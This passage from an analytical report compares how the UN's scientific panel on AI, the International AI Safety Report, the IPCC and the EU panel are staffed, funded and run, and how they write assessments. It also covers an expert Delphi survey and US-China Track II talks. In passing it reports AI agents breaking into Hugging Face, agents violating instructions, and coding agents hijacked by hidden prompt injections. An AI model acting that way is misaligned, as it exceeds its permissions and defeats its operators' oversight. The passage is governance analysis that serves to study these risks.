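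Under the compromise, the secretary-general held an open call and recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries for the 40 places, according to the *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations announced that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates.

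The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of appointees. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no recorded vote, so the result is better evidence of weak opposition than of universal support.

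The American delegate called the panel and its annual governance dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the UN not to try to "regulate or stifle" the technology. The panel has no regulatory power, so the objection about regulation fits poorly. The United States also complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members, according to an AP report that the Inquirer carried. That complaint is harder to dismiss, because the UN has published its criteria and the number of applicants, but its public account of the selection does not explain how reviewers ranked the 2,600 applicants.

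*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a different procedure during the negotiations. An advisory council would have approved the slate, and experts could not have had direct ties to industry or government, which would have excluded several current members. This procedure might not have won over the United States either, since its main objection was that the UN should not be doing this work. The United States voted no even though the Global North got most of the insulation from governments that it had asked for.

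Ukraine's delegate had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, whom he linked to a leading state-owned bank. Neznamov is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject him alone. It abstained but supported a joint statement that welcomed the panel. A vote on each name would have let countries oppose individual nominees, but it would also have let governments bargain over which scientists to block.

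The International AI Safety Report avoided such a vote because one government started it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) explains that Britain commissioned Bengio as chair. Other governments' nominees only advise him. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* listed these nominees, including a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the chief technology officer of Sony. This arrangement is quick to set up and protects the text, but most countries have no seat because only those Britain invited to Bletchley could nominate someone.

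### Size, balance and term

The panel has 40 members, which is few for a subject that ranges from child safety to computer chips. The resolution asks for a balance of regions and sexes, allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and bars UN employees. The members are 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries.

Limiting members by nationality does not restrict where they work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* shows eight members with posts at American universities, though it lists only two under the United States. The members listed under Senegal and Latvia both teach at Princeton, and those listed under Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis also work at American universities. They can still represent the places they come from well, and many of the best-equipped laboratories are in the US. But a government that cares about local conditions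 may want to know how many members live under those conditions. At the vote, China's delegate asked that the panel's methods reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development, and Iran's delegate made a similar request.

The EU panel has a looser limit on numbers but a stricter one on geography. It must include one to three experts from each EU and associated European country. At least 80% of its members must come from those countries, which leaves at most 12 of the 60 places for everyone else. In comments on the draft rules, the Future of Life Institute had argued that advanced expertise on AI risk is scarce and that the panel could include outsiders and still keep a European majority. A tight geographical quota makes member states more comfortable with a panel that can trigger action against a company, but it also limits the panel's expertise.

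Members of the UN panel serve for three years, until 11 February 2029. Experts on the EU panel serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. Short terms make it easier to bring in people who understand the latest systems, but experts who hope to be reappointed may hesitate to embarrass the office that decides.

### Who writes the rules

Before disagreements arise, a panel needs rules of procedure that state whether a majority is enough for a decision, whether the minority can publish its view, and whether a company's employee may draft the passage about that company.

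In the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments sets these rules, and a smaller elected bureau administers them. The UN panel has no such plenary. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for it and passed a vague resolution instead. That left the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write the rules they would then apply. The panel's 40 members meet mostly online, and most have no experience of UN procedure.

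A panel that writes its own rules doesn't have to accept a government veto hidden in an annex. It can also change a method that proves too slow. IPCC assessments, by comparison, take six or seven years. But outsiders can trust the panel's rules only if they can read them. At the February vote, Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public. Britain had published similar principles and procedures for the Safety Report in February 2024, three months before the interim edition. They allow the report to note dissenting views where disagreement persists.

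### Who pays and who runs the office

The General Assembly created the UN panel without giving it a budget of its own. The Assembly asked for secretariat support "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions, which must be made public.

The panel's July report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund that grew from the fortune of eBay's founder. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the names alone are too little information, since the report doesn't give the amounts, any conditions, or the split between money and in-kind help. They also found it awkward that a panel worried about the concentration of AI in rich countries and firms depends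 on three rich governments and a fund with roots in the technology industry.

Spain was one of two countries that steered the founding resolution through the Assembly. It also offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid in April, and it is a donor. Spain may simply be enthusiastic about the panel, but when one country helps in so many ways, readers have good reason to ask what each contribution paid for. Tucker and colleagues would pool donations so that no government's money is tied to a particular product.

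Ahmed (2026) made a more serious allegation in September, reporting in the newspaper article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. A tie between a donor and a company is a reason to demand itemised accounts, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed a finding.

Governments had been just as wary of the UN's own staff. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for digital mandates and shrinking donations, and sometimes lobby governments to strengthen their own position. Member states therefore wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics. They also did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and called instead for help from across the UN system.

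That office ended up coordinating the secretariat anyway, under its head, Amandeep Gill, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The same three bodies reviewed the candidates. The panel describes the secretariat's job as providing logistical, administrative and "other substantive support" on request, which goes somewhat beyond what governments intended, as Oweke reports it. Gill was also the UN's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel, and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee there, sits on the UN panel. These ties add to the overlap created by Bengio's two positions as chair.

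The panel says that its secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings. Tucker and colleagues want a formal firewall because the office has its own policy goals. Neither of the other two AI bodies is fully independent of its sponsor. In 2024 the UK government ran the Safety Report's secretariat from its AI Safety Institute, with one additional member from Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The European Commission pays its experts for tasks the AI Office requests.

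### How members declare their interests

Candidates for the UN panel had to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and appointed members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, so the UN may know about conflicts of interest that governments and the public cannot see.

The panel includes people who work for the industry. Four members work mainly for large American technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Others, including Román Orús of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, have founded companies. On 21 September 2026, the panel's members page listed these affiliations but no declarations of interest.

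The panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach, published that same day, assessed the conduct of OpenAI's agents. Three members' employers had something to gain or lose from the wording, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google DeepMind and Meta compete with it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presented the brief as an "advance unedited version". According to Oweke, thematic briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. A published rule on when members must stand aside would have been useful.

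Without such a rule, readers have to guess at motives and can easily guess wrong. At an event in New York on the day of the brief's release, AFP asked Barral about warnings that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". That sounds convenient for a Google DeepMind executive, but The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Ressa and Bengio, neither of whom works for an AI company, made similar points at the same event.

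The EU requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which excludes company experts despite their knowledge. Each expert must also make a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must manage potential conflicts. Such a strict independence requirement is easier to defend when a panel can trigger an investigation of a company. For a panel that only reviews published research, it may be better to admit company scientists and publish what they own and who pays them.

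Other scientific bodies fall between full publication and none. Tucker and colleagues describe three:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes individual disclosure forms in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

The UN panel could therefore keep its members' declarations private and still follow a respectable precedent, provided that it had a committee to check them. News coverage since August does not indicate that the panel has published declarations or rules of procedure. It could have posted them without an announcement, but on 1 July the menu on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's website had only a general "Resources" page and no page for rules.

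### The four bodies side by side

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reviews evidence on the safety of advanced AI | Reviews research on non-military AI | Reviews climate research | Helps enforce rules on general-purpose AI |
| Who takes part | A chair and over 100 contributing experts, with advisers from 30 countries and three international bodies in July 2025 | 40 experts | Member governments and the scientists who write for them | Up to 60 experts |
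| Who appoints | Britain commissioned the chair; governments and international bodies nominate the advisers | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Governments elect the leaders and nominate many of the authors | European Commission |
| Term | Edition by edition | Three years | One assessment cycle for the leaders | Two years, renewable |
| Who writes the rules | Britain published the principles and procedures | The panel's own leaders | Plenary of governments | The Commission sets the detailed arrangements |
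| Final say on the text | Chair and writers | The panel | Experts on the main reports; governments approve the summaries | The panel, by simple majority for alerts |
| Money and staff | British government secretariat in 2024 | Voluntary donors; a UN office coordinates the staff | Mixed funding, including voluntary donors | The Commission pays for assigned tasks |
| Members' interests | Britain's summary of the procedures sets no rule | Members disclose to the UN; no duty to publish | Confidential disclosure to a standing committee | Public declarations; no ties to AI providers |
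| Source | UK government | UN General Assembly | Oweke, Tucker and colleagues | artificialintelligenceact.eu |

Of the three, the IPCC gives governments the largest role and takes the longest to produce its reports, while the Safety Report gives governments the smallest formal role. Like the IPCC, the UN panel claims to represent the world, but it is set up more like the Safety Report, with wide freedom for its experts and little formal structure around them. This combination explains much of the criticism the panel has received.

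### The critics and the panel's answers

Oweke, the more hopeful critic, wrote in June that the panel's independence from governments gave it wide latitude to design good methods, and that its authority would depend on the choices it made before its first annual report. He asked the panel to make procedural decisions openly, include a range of perspectives, and select evidence and review drafts rigorously.

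A week after the report came out, Tucker and colleagues argued that it had failed to show how the panel secures its independence. Besides the missing information on money and interests, they raised three objections about method. First, the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, yet the report presents a "smoothed" consensus. Second, the report warns that developers assess their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Third, it puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms of existing systems without explaining how the panel ranked its topics, and this emphasis matches the research of some prominent members. They added that none of this is evidence of capture.

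The available responses from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI predate the critique, so they answer it only in part. At the launch, Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", explaining that members who disagreed had moved towards the centre and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of alarmism, but it rather supports the critics on disagreement, since readers who see only the common minimum can't tell what the members argued about. On priorities, the panel said it was addressing some of the most pressing issues, not the full range. It did cover present harms, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs. Whether it gave them enough space is a matter of judgement, which would be easier to discuss if the panel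 published a method for choosing topics.

The panel's best excuse is that it had little time. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February, and they first met in March and wrote the report in about a month and a half. If the panel had spent its first six months on procedure, it would have had nothing to give governments in Geneva. But most of what Tucker and colleagues ask for would not slow it down much now. They want the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, keep a public record of its deliberations and show competing views where members differ. They would leave the firewall and pooled funding to governments and the UN. Virginia Dignum, one of those colleagues, wanted the panel to exist and sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

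### How a bad design shows itself

Undisclosed interests tend to surface when they do the most damage, while a report is in the news and somebody dislikes it. Byline Times published its allegations four days after the brief on Hugging Face, in a week when world leaders were at the UN. Anyone judging a panel can check its disclosure beforehand by picking a member and seeing how long it takes to find out who pays them, what they own and which topics they must stay out of. If a journalist has to uncover this information, the panel will be defending its members instead of its findings.

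Boycotts are harder to recognise, because governments can withhold support without voting against a panel. They may leave a seat empty, send someone too junior to have influence, or stop replying to drafts. Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone to the Safety Report's advisory panel in July 2025, which might have been deliberate or just an administrative delay. The American vote against the UN panel was a clear rejection, yet two American professors joined it. The panel would probably be hurt more if American companies refused to share information than it was by the vote.

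The most common failure is that nobody uses the panel's report. It is also the easiest to overlook, because launches produce headlines. The signs come months later, when officials draft rules or negotiating positions without citing the findings, or commission a new study of a question the panel has supposedly answered. The cause may be poor design, such as a report that arrives after the decision or does not address the question ministers were asking. It may also be politics, which choosing different members cannot fix.

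The General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in 2027, before the UN panel's members finish their terms. It may then decide whether the panel's terms of reference should continue.

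## Writing an assessment that many governments can accept

An assessment helps negotiators only if governments on opposite sides accept it as a fair account of the evidence. The IPCC seeks that acceptance by giving governments a say in its summaries, while the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel leave the final wording to their experts. The UN panel finished its July 2026 preliminary report about three months after its members first met, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

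### Scope

Member governments approve the outline of each IPCC report, so a country can object to a chapter years before it appears. The Safety Report's team, by contrast, chose its own scope. After consultations for the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They kept only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which they called "emerging risks", because they thought a rigorous review was most valuable where the science was least developed. They left broader concerns to other bodies, including the UN panel.

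The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered seven domains, including AI science, farming, the economy, democracy and child safety, in a main text of about 36 pages. The Safety Report has about 130 pages on its narrower subject, including eight on loss of control alone. Because the panel's scope is wide, nearly every government finds something that matters to it. An agriculture ministry, for example, can read about early-warning schemes in 12 countries that seem to have helped households keep eating well when harvests were at risk. But the panel had little room to explain how strong the evidence for each finding was. It also left out military uses, as its mandate requires, and interpreted that exclusion as covering the military side of chemical and biological misuse.

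Tucker and colleagues' complaint that frontier risks crowd out present harms fits the publicity of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI better than its report. The central warning on the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and the panel's first brief dealt with loss of control. But only one of the report's ten boxed features is mainly about dangerous frontier capabilities. Others describe the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot, deepfakes in elections, and translation software that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. The Safety Report is more open to the complaint because its writers deliberately dropped bias and privacy. They say another body covers those subjects, but that defence holds only as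 long as the UN panel covers them thoroughly.

### Evidence

Both AI bodies review published research rather than run their own experiments. They include many preprints that have not been peer reviewed, because waiting for journals would put them well behind the technology. Bengio and colleagues released their report in February, using evidence published before December 2025.

Companies that build AI models produce much of the evidence about them. The UN panel's feature on cyberattacks illustrates the reliance on developers that Tucker and colleagues criticised. It describes how a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and its sources include Anthropic's own announcement of the project. But the panel also gives a figure from a user of the technology. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with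 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

A panel that refused developers' data would have almost nothing to report on models that the public cannot use. A panel that uses the data can at least tell readers where it came from. The Safety Report puts an asterisk on citations to work by AI companies, while the UN panel's reference list has no such mark. But the asterisk covers only work by the companies themselves. METR's study of how long a task AI agents can complete has no asterisk because METR is a non-profit, yet Tucker and colleagues count the doubling time it reports among evidence from developers or people close to them.

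### Review and disagreement

More than 30 people write the Safety Report. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to the government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The 2026 reviewers came from about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers take up comments "where appropriate". The review lets companies correct mistakes about their own products but also argue for gentler wording, and readers can't tell which they did. The IPCC addresses this problem by publishing reviewers' comments with the authors' replies.

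The UN panel does not describe any outside review of its preliminary report, which it calls a foundation for wider consultation with external experts. Three staff members of the United Nations University helped edit and draft the report, and they answered to the panel on substance.

The two reports also differ in how they handle disagreement. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the Safety Report, and the text often presents rival views side by side. For example, Bengio and colleagues include four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, and they treat all four as plausible without saying which is most likely. In one, progress stalls and systems still need a lot of human help. In another, AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive work.

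Tucker and colleagues are only partly right that the UN panel smoothed over disagreement. The panel reports disagreement between studies, such as economic forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. But it doesn't show any disagreement among its own 40 members. Attributing views to members would admittedly invite each government to quote the scientist it likes best, but a panel can set out competing positions without attaching names to them, as the Safety Report does.

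### Stating confidence

Words like "likely" mean different things to different readers, and translation makes this worse. The IPCC therefore gives its authors fixed meanings for them:

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

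IPCC authors also rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how consistent it is. They can therefore have high confidence in a finding even if nobody can put a probability on it.

The Safety Report's summary uses "likely" and "plausible" without giving probabilities. Bengio and colleagues instead describe what "most experts agree" AI can and cannot do, and end sections with a list of gaps in the evidence. Occasionally they give numbers from other people's surveys. One pilot study asked whether AI might soon advance so quickly that six years' worth of progress would take two. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance, while the median "superforecaster", a generalist with a strong record of prediction, gave it 8%. The report includes both figures, so a minister can see how far apart the two groups are.

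The UN panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including effects on jobs and the effectiveness of governance measures. It doesn't rate its confidence in its other findings, and Tucker and colleagues urged it to adopt calibrated language for expressing uncertainty. The IPCC's probabilities would be hard to apply to AI risks with no track record. The IPCC's confidence scale would be much easier to adopt, because authors need only judge the evidence they have already read.

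### The summary for policymakers

Few ministers read beyond the summary, so governments care most about its wording. Scientists draft each IPCC summary and governments send comments. Government delegates then meet with the scientists and go through the text sentence by sentence until no government objects. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. This process makes it hard for a government to disown the result.

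Getting many governments to accept a text takes time and can mean cutting content. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped write the IPCC's 2014 assessment, complained afterwards that delegates had deleted nearly three-quarters of the summary's passage on international cooperation, because any text that made one government uncomfortable had to be removed. The full chapters kept the material, but far fewer people read them.

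Neither AI body holds a session for governments to approve its text, so no government can delete a finding about itself. But both bodies also lose the scrutiny of readers who are looking for mistakes. According to the UN panel's main text, about six in ten American workers in 2018 had a kind of job that nobody did in 1940. In the executive summary, the figure is "over 60%", the year is 1945 and the United States is not mentioned. The main text also describes automated laboratories that produce over ten times as much data in materials research. According to the summary, they increased the speed of discovery tenfold, which is a much bigger claim. An outside reviewer could probably have caught both mistakes in a few hours.

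### One finding, from study to summary

METR's study of task length shows how a result changes by the time it reaches a minister. Its researchers estimated how long software tasks take human professionals and tested AI agents on the same tasks to find the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. In the version that Bengio and colleagues cite, the best systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people about half an hour, and 50% of the time on tasks that take just over two hours. The 80% length had doubled roughly every seven months for six years.

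The Safety Report's main text gives these details and warns that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses, and that the test tasks leave out common difficulties of real work, such as incomplete information. It adds that if the trend continued, AI could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The report's opening list of key developments is less precise. It says agents can "reliably" complete some half-hour tasks, although an 80% success rate means they fail one in five. The executive summary leaves out the doubling time and says only that current trends are consistent with continued improvement.

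The UN panel gave a doubling time of four to seven months in its executive summary without stating a success rate, and added that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take days or weeks if the pace held. The panel's chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months, which shortened to 4.6 months after October 2024. The range seems to combine the older, slower pace with the newer, faster one, but a reader would naturally take it as a margin of error and miss the acceleration.

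The seven-month figure was already becoming outdated when the Safety Report used it. In a shorter update that the UK government published in October 2025, the same team had reported that the 50% length rose from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year, a doubling every four and a half months or less. Seven months was a fair average over six years, but it didn't describe the latest year well. An agent that starts at half an hour needs four doublings to reach a full eight-hour working day, which takes 28 months at the older pace and just over 18 at the pace in the UN panel's chart. A government that relied on the older figure would expect the change almost ten months too late.

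### What the two reports found

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Gold-medal mathematics, but "jagged": systems still fail at some simple tasks | Best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Misuse | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks; several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons | Hidden instructions tricked coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts; women and girls are the targets of 99% of deepfake videos |
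| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas | Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not exist |
| Safeguards | Improving, but users can still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request; 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few people measure whether they work |
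| Left open | Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more; how fast AI will progress | The overall effect on jobs; how far AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic |
| Source | Bengio and colleagues | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |

The reports overlap heavily, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma, and two of the panel's members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report.

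The Safety Report and the UN panel's report differ most on loss of control. The Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judged in February that current systems could not do this. The UN panel's July report described a lack of reliable safeguards and evidence that agents already violate instructions. Both can be true, but officials will quote the February report to justify waiting and the July report to justify acting. Three weeks after the UN report came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This was not loss of control by the Safety Report's definition, because people stopped it, but the February judgment was much less reassuring by then.

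### Stopping short of recommendations

Like the UN panel, the Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. The UN panel's co-chairs worry that making them would politicise the work. Another reason is that people who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about how much risk its benefits justify, and AI researchers have no special authority on that question. A government that rejects a panel's advice may also reject the facts that came with it. The UN panel hopes that its scientific character will help its findings outlast changes of government.

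A ban on recommendations leaves officials without help in comparing their options, and it also fails to keep out value judgements. The panel wrote that AI agents are a step change that "demands action" and that the law should give companies incentives to develop safer systems. It also called a UN-based platform for dialogue a promising option. These statements are in effect recommendations, but they lack the comparison of costs and alternatives that a recommendation needs.

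Tucker and colleagues thought the panel's account of existing rules also contained a policy judgement. They argued that it focused on how inadequate governance frameworks are when it could have built on instruments already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. They feared that governments would turn to improvised measures, citing June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The panel cannot have prompted that, since it had not yet published anything. The panel acknowledged that most of the necessary instruments already exist, but it had little to report on how well they work.

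The IPCC uses conditional statements to make its reports more useful without telling governments what to do. For example, it says that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require emissions to fall by a certain amount by a certain year. Governments still choose the goal. An AI panel could do the same, and the UN panel came close when it explained that outsiders can check closed models for dishonesty only if companies give them deeper access.

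### Keeping up between editions

Bengio wrote in October 2025 that AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, with significant changes sometimes coming within weeks. His team therefore began producing Key Updates, short reports on whatever had changed most since the last full edition. The UK government published the first that month. It covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight. A second followed in November, on technical safeguards and risk management.

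Even short updates go out of date quickly. The October update put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam at about 26%, and by July 2026 the UN panel was reporting 45%. Officials also have to notice when a new number replaces an old one. The October update reported the faster growth rate for task length, but the full report that followed went back to the long-run average.

The UN panel plans thematic briefs for the same purpose. In July it named possible subjects such as the environment, child safety, courts and financial markets. Then the Hugging Face breach became public, and the first brief was about AI agents. A panel that can change its plans like this will be more useful in a crisis, but it may keep postponing work on harms that develop more slowly. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027.

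### Asking experts for probabilities

Experts can also give governments numbers without agreeing on a text. In a Delphi study, participants answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see everyone's answers and reasons before each new round. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

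The experts considered 24 risks and rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. They answered three main questions:

- How severe will the harm be over the next five years? Each expert spread 100 points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for business as usual and once for a world in which governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions.
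- How vulnerable are seven types of actor and 14 sectors of the economy?
- How much responsibility does each actor have for dealing with the risk?

"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to rights or democracy. Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

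| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The experts mostly assigned responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They saw AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable. The researchers counted a rating as consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. They set no such test for severity, where experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, so the averages in the table don't represent the view of a typical expert.

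The percentages are hard to use because the definition of catastrophe covers both a loss of $100 billion and a million deaths. The loss is far more likely, and is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina in 2005. An expert who feared one very expensive cyberattack and another who feared a pandemic could have raised the same figure. In an earlier forecasting tournament, where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Adding up the 24 risks would not give an overall chance of disaster either, because they overlap and one may set off another.

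The results also depend on who took part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that 79% of their participants came from Europe or North America. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The study isn't independent confirmation of the two reports, because its participants included Aleksandra Korolova of the UN panel and several of the Safety Report's writers.

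Experts can also be too cautious about how fast AI improves. Bengio and colleagues cited a forecast on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, in which experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The UN panel put the best score at 88% in 2026. The forecast and the reported score may not cover exactly the same problems, but the forecast appears to have been at least four years too slow.

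## Unofficial talks between scientists from rival countries

A scientific report can give the US and Chinese governments the same facts, but neither can learn from it how the other would react to a proposal. Scientists and former officials from the two countries try to find that out in Track II dialogues, where nobody speaks for a government. These meetings continued through a two-year gap in formal talks between the governments on AI risk.

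### Choosing the participants

In October 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise such dialogues. The three writers based their advice on earlier dialogues between rivals, research on Track II diplomacy and their own experience. They did not measure which practices produce results, so the advice still needs testing.

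Organisers need people who understand the technology and whom officials will listen to, and few people meet both conditions. Guest and colleagues mainly had in mind technical specialists from American and Chinese institutions, at least. A machine-learning researcher can tell whether a proposed safety test would work. Former officials, such as diplomats, can tell whether a ministry would accept it, and a meeting without any of them can easily produce ideas that no government could use.

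Guest and colleagues also advised inviting people who are keen to cooperate on safety. That keeps a meeting constructive, but a government can learn little from it about what less worried experts think. They suggested adding participants from other countries, so that outsiders are less likely to see the event as a contest between two powers. They also suggested meeting in a place on fairly good terms with both, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Funding should also come from sources that neither side regards as partisan.

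Participants should understand how little influence their counterparts may have. Otherwise, if a professor argues for restraint and a laboratory in her country then does the opposite, colleagues abroad may conclude that she misled them.

### Confidentiality and the agenda

Guest and colleagues recommended something like the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. They were less sure about hiding the guest list. Secrecy makes it easier for some people to attend, but outsiders may take the meeting less seriously, so organisers could publish only some of the names.

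Participants must also avoid giving away dangerous or commercial knowledge. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a second IAPS guide, distinguished two kinds of leak. In proliferation, a rival learns how to build AI systems with more offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. In "unintended capabilities disclosure", a rival learns how good a country's systems already are, against the wishes of that country's government.

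Discussing safety research can also give away useful knowledge. Guest and Williams gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour. It makes a model both safer and more useful to its owner. Participants may also reveal capabilities on purpose to build trust, or by accident when they describe which research areas their company is investing in.

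The middle column below gives topics that Guest and Williams considered lower-risk. The last column applies their two concerns to each topic.

| Topic | Lower-risk discussion | What to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Unpublished technical details of a company's models |
| Technical safety | Spotting when a system behaves abnormally; keeping several AI systems safe when they interact | Methods that also make a model more capable or easier to use |
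| Testing | Rules for rigorous safety tests; how to test whether a model could evade oversight | Unpublished results on hacking or weapons skills |
| National rules | What each country has learned from regulating AI | Weak points in AI systems that run critical infrastructure |
| International rules | Red lines; which risks need international action; new institutions | How close a country's own systems are to a red line |

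Company practice and regulation are safe subjects partly because much of the information is already public. Organisers must therefore choose between a cautious agenda that may teach officials little and a more useful one that laboratories may forbid their staff to discuss. Spies might also target attendees whatever the topic, a risk that Guest and Williams did not address.

### Drafting a statement and briefing governments

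Guest and colleagues wanted participants to work on questions together instead of negotiating. A facilitator can point out when people are talking past each other, share technical findings that some participants haven't seen, and split a deadlocked meeting into smaller groups. Translators and a bilingual glossary of safety terms also help, and experts from both sides can write the glossary together.

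After a meeting, the scientists may publish a joint statement. Each government may hold back on safety because it assumes the other won't act, and a joint statement can weaken that assumption by showing that experts in both countries are worried. The organisers should bring ideas to the meeting but let participants change them. That is difficult in a two-day meeting, because most of the statement probably has to be drafted before anyone arrives.

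Guest and colleagues warned that a government may regard a private group's talks as unauthorised foreign policy, and that meeting scientists from a rival country can damage a participant's career or credibility. Telling officials about the talks beforehand makes these problems less likely, but officials may then try to shape what the participant says.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

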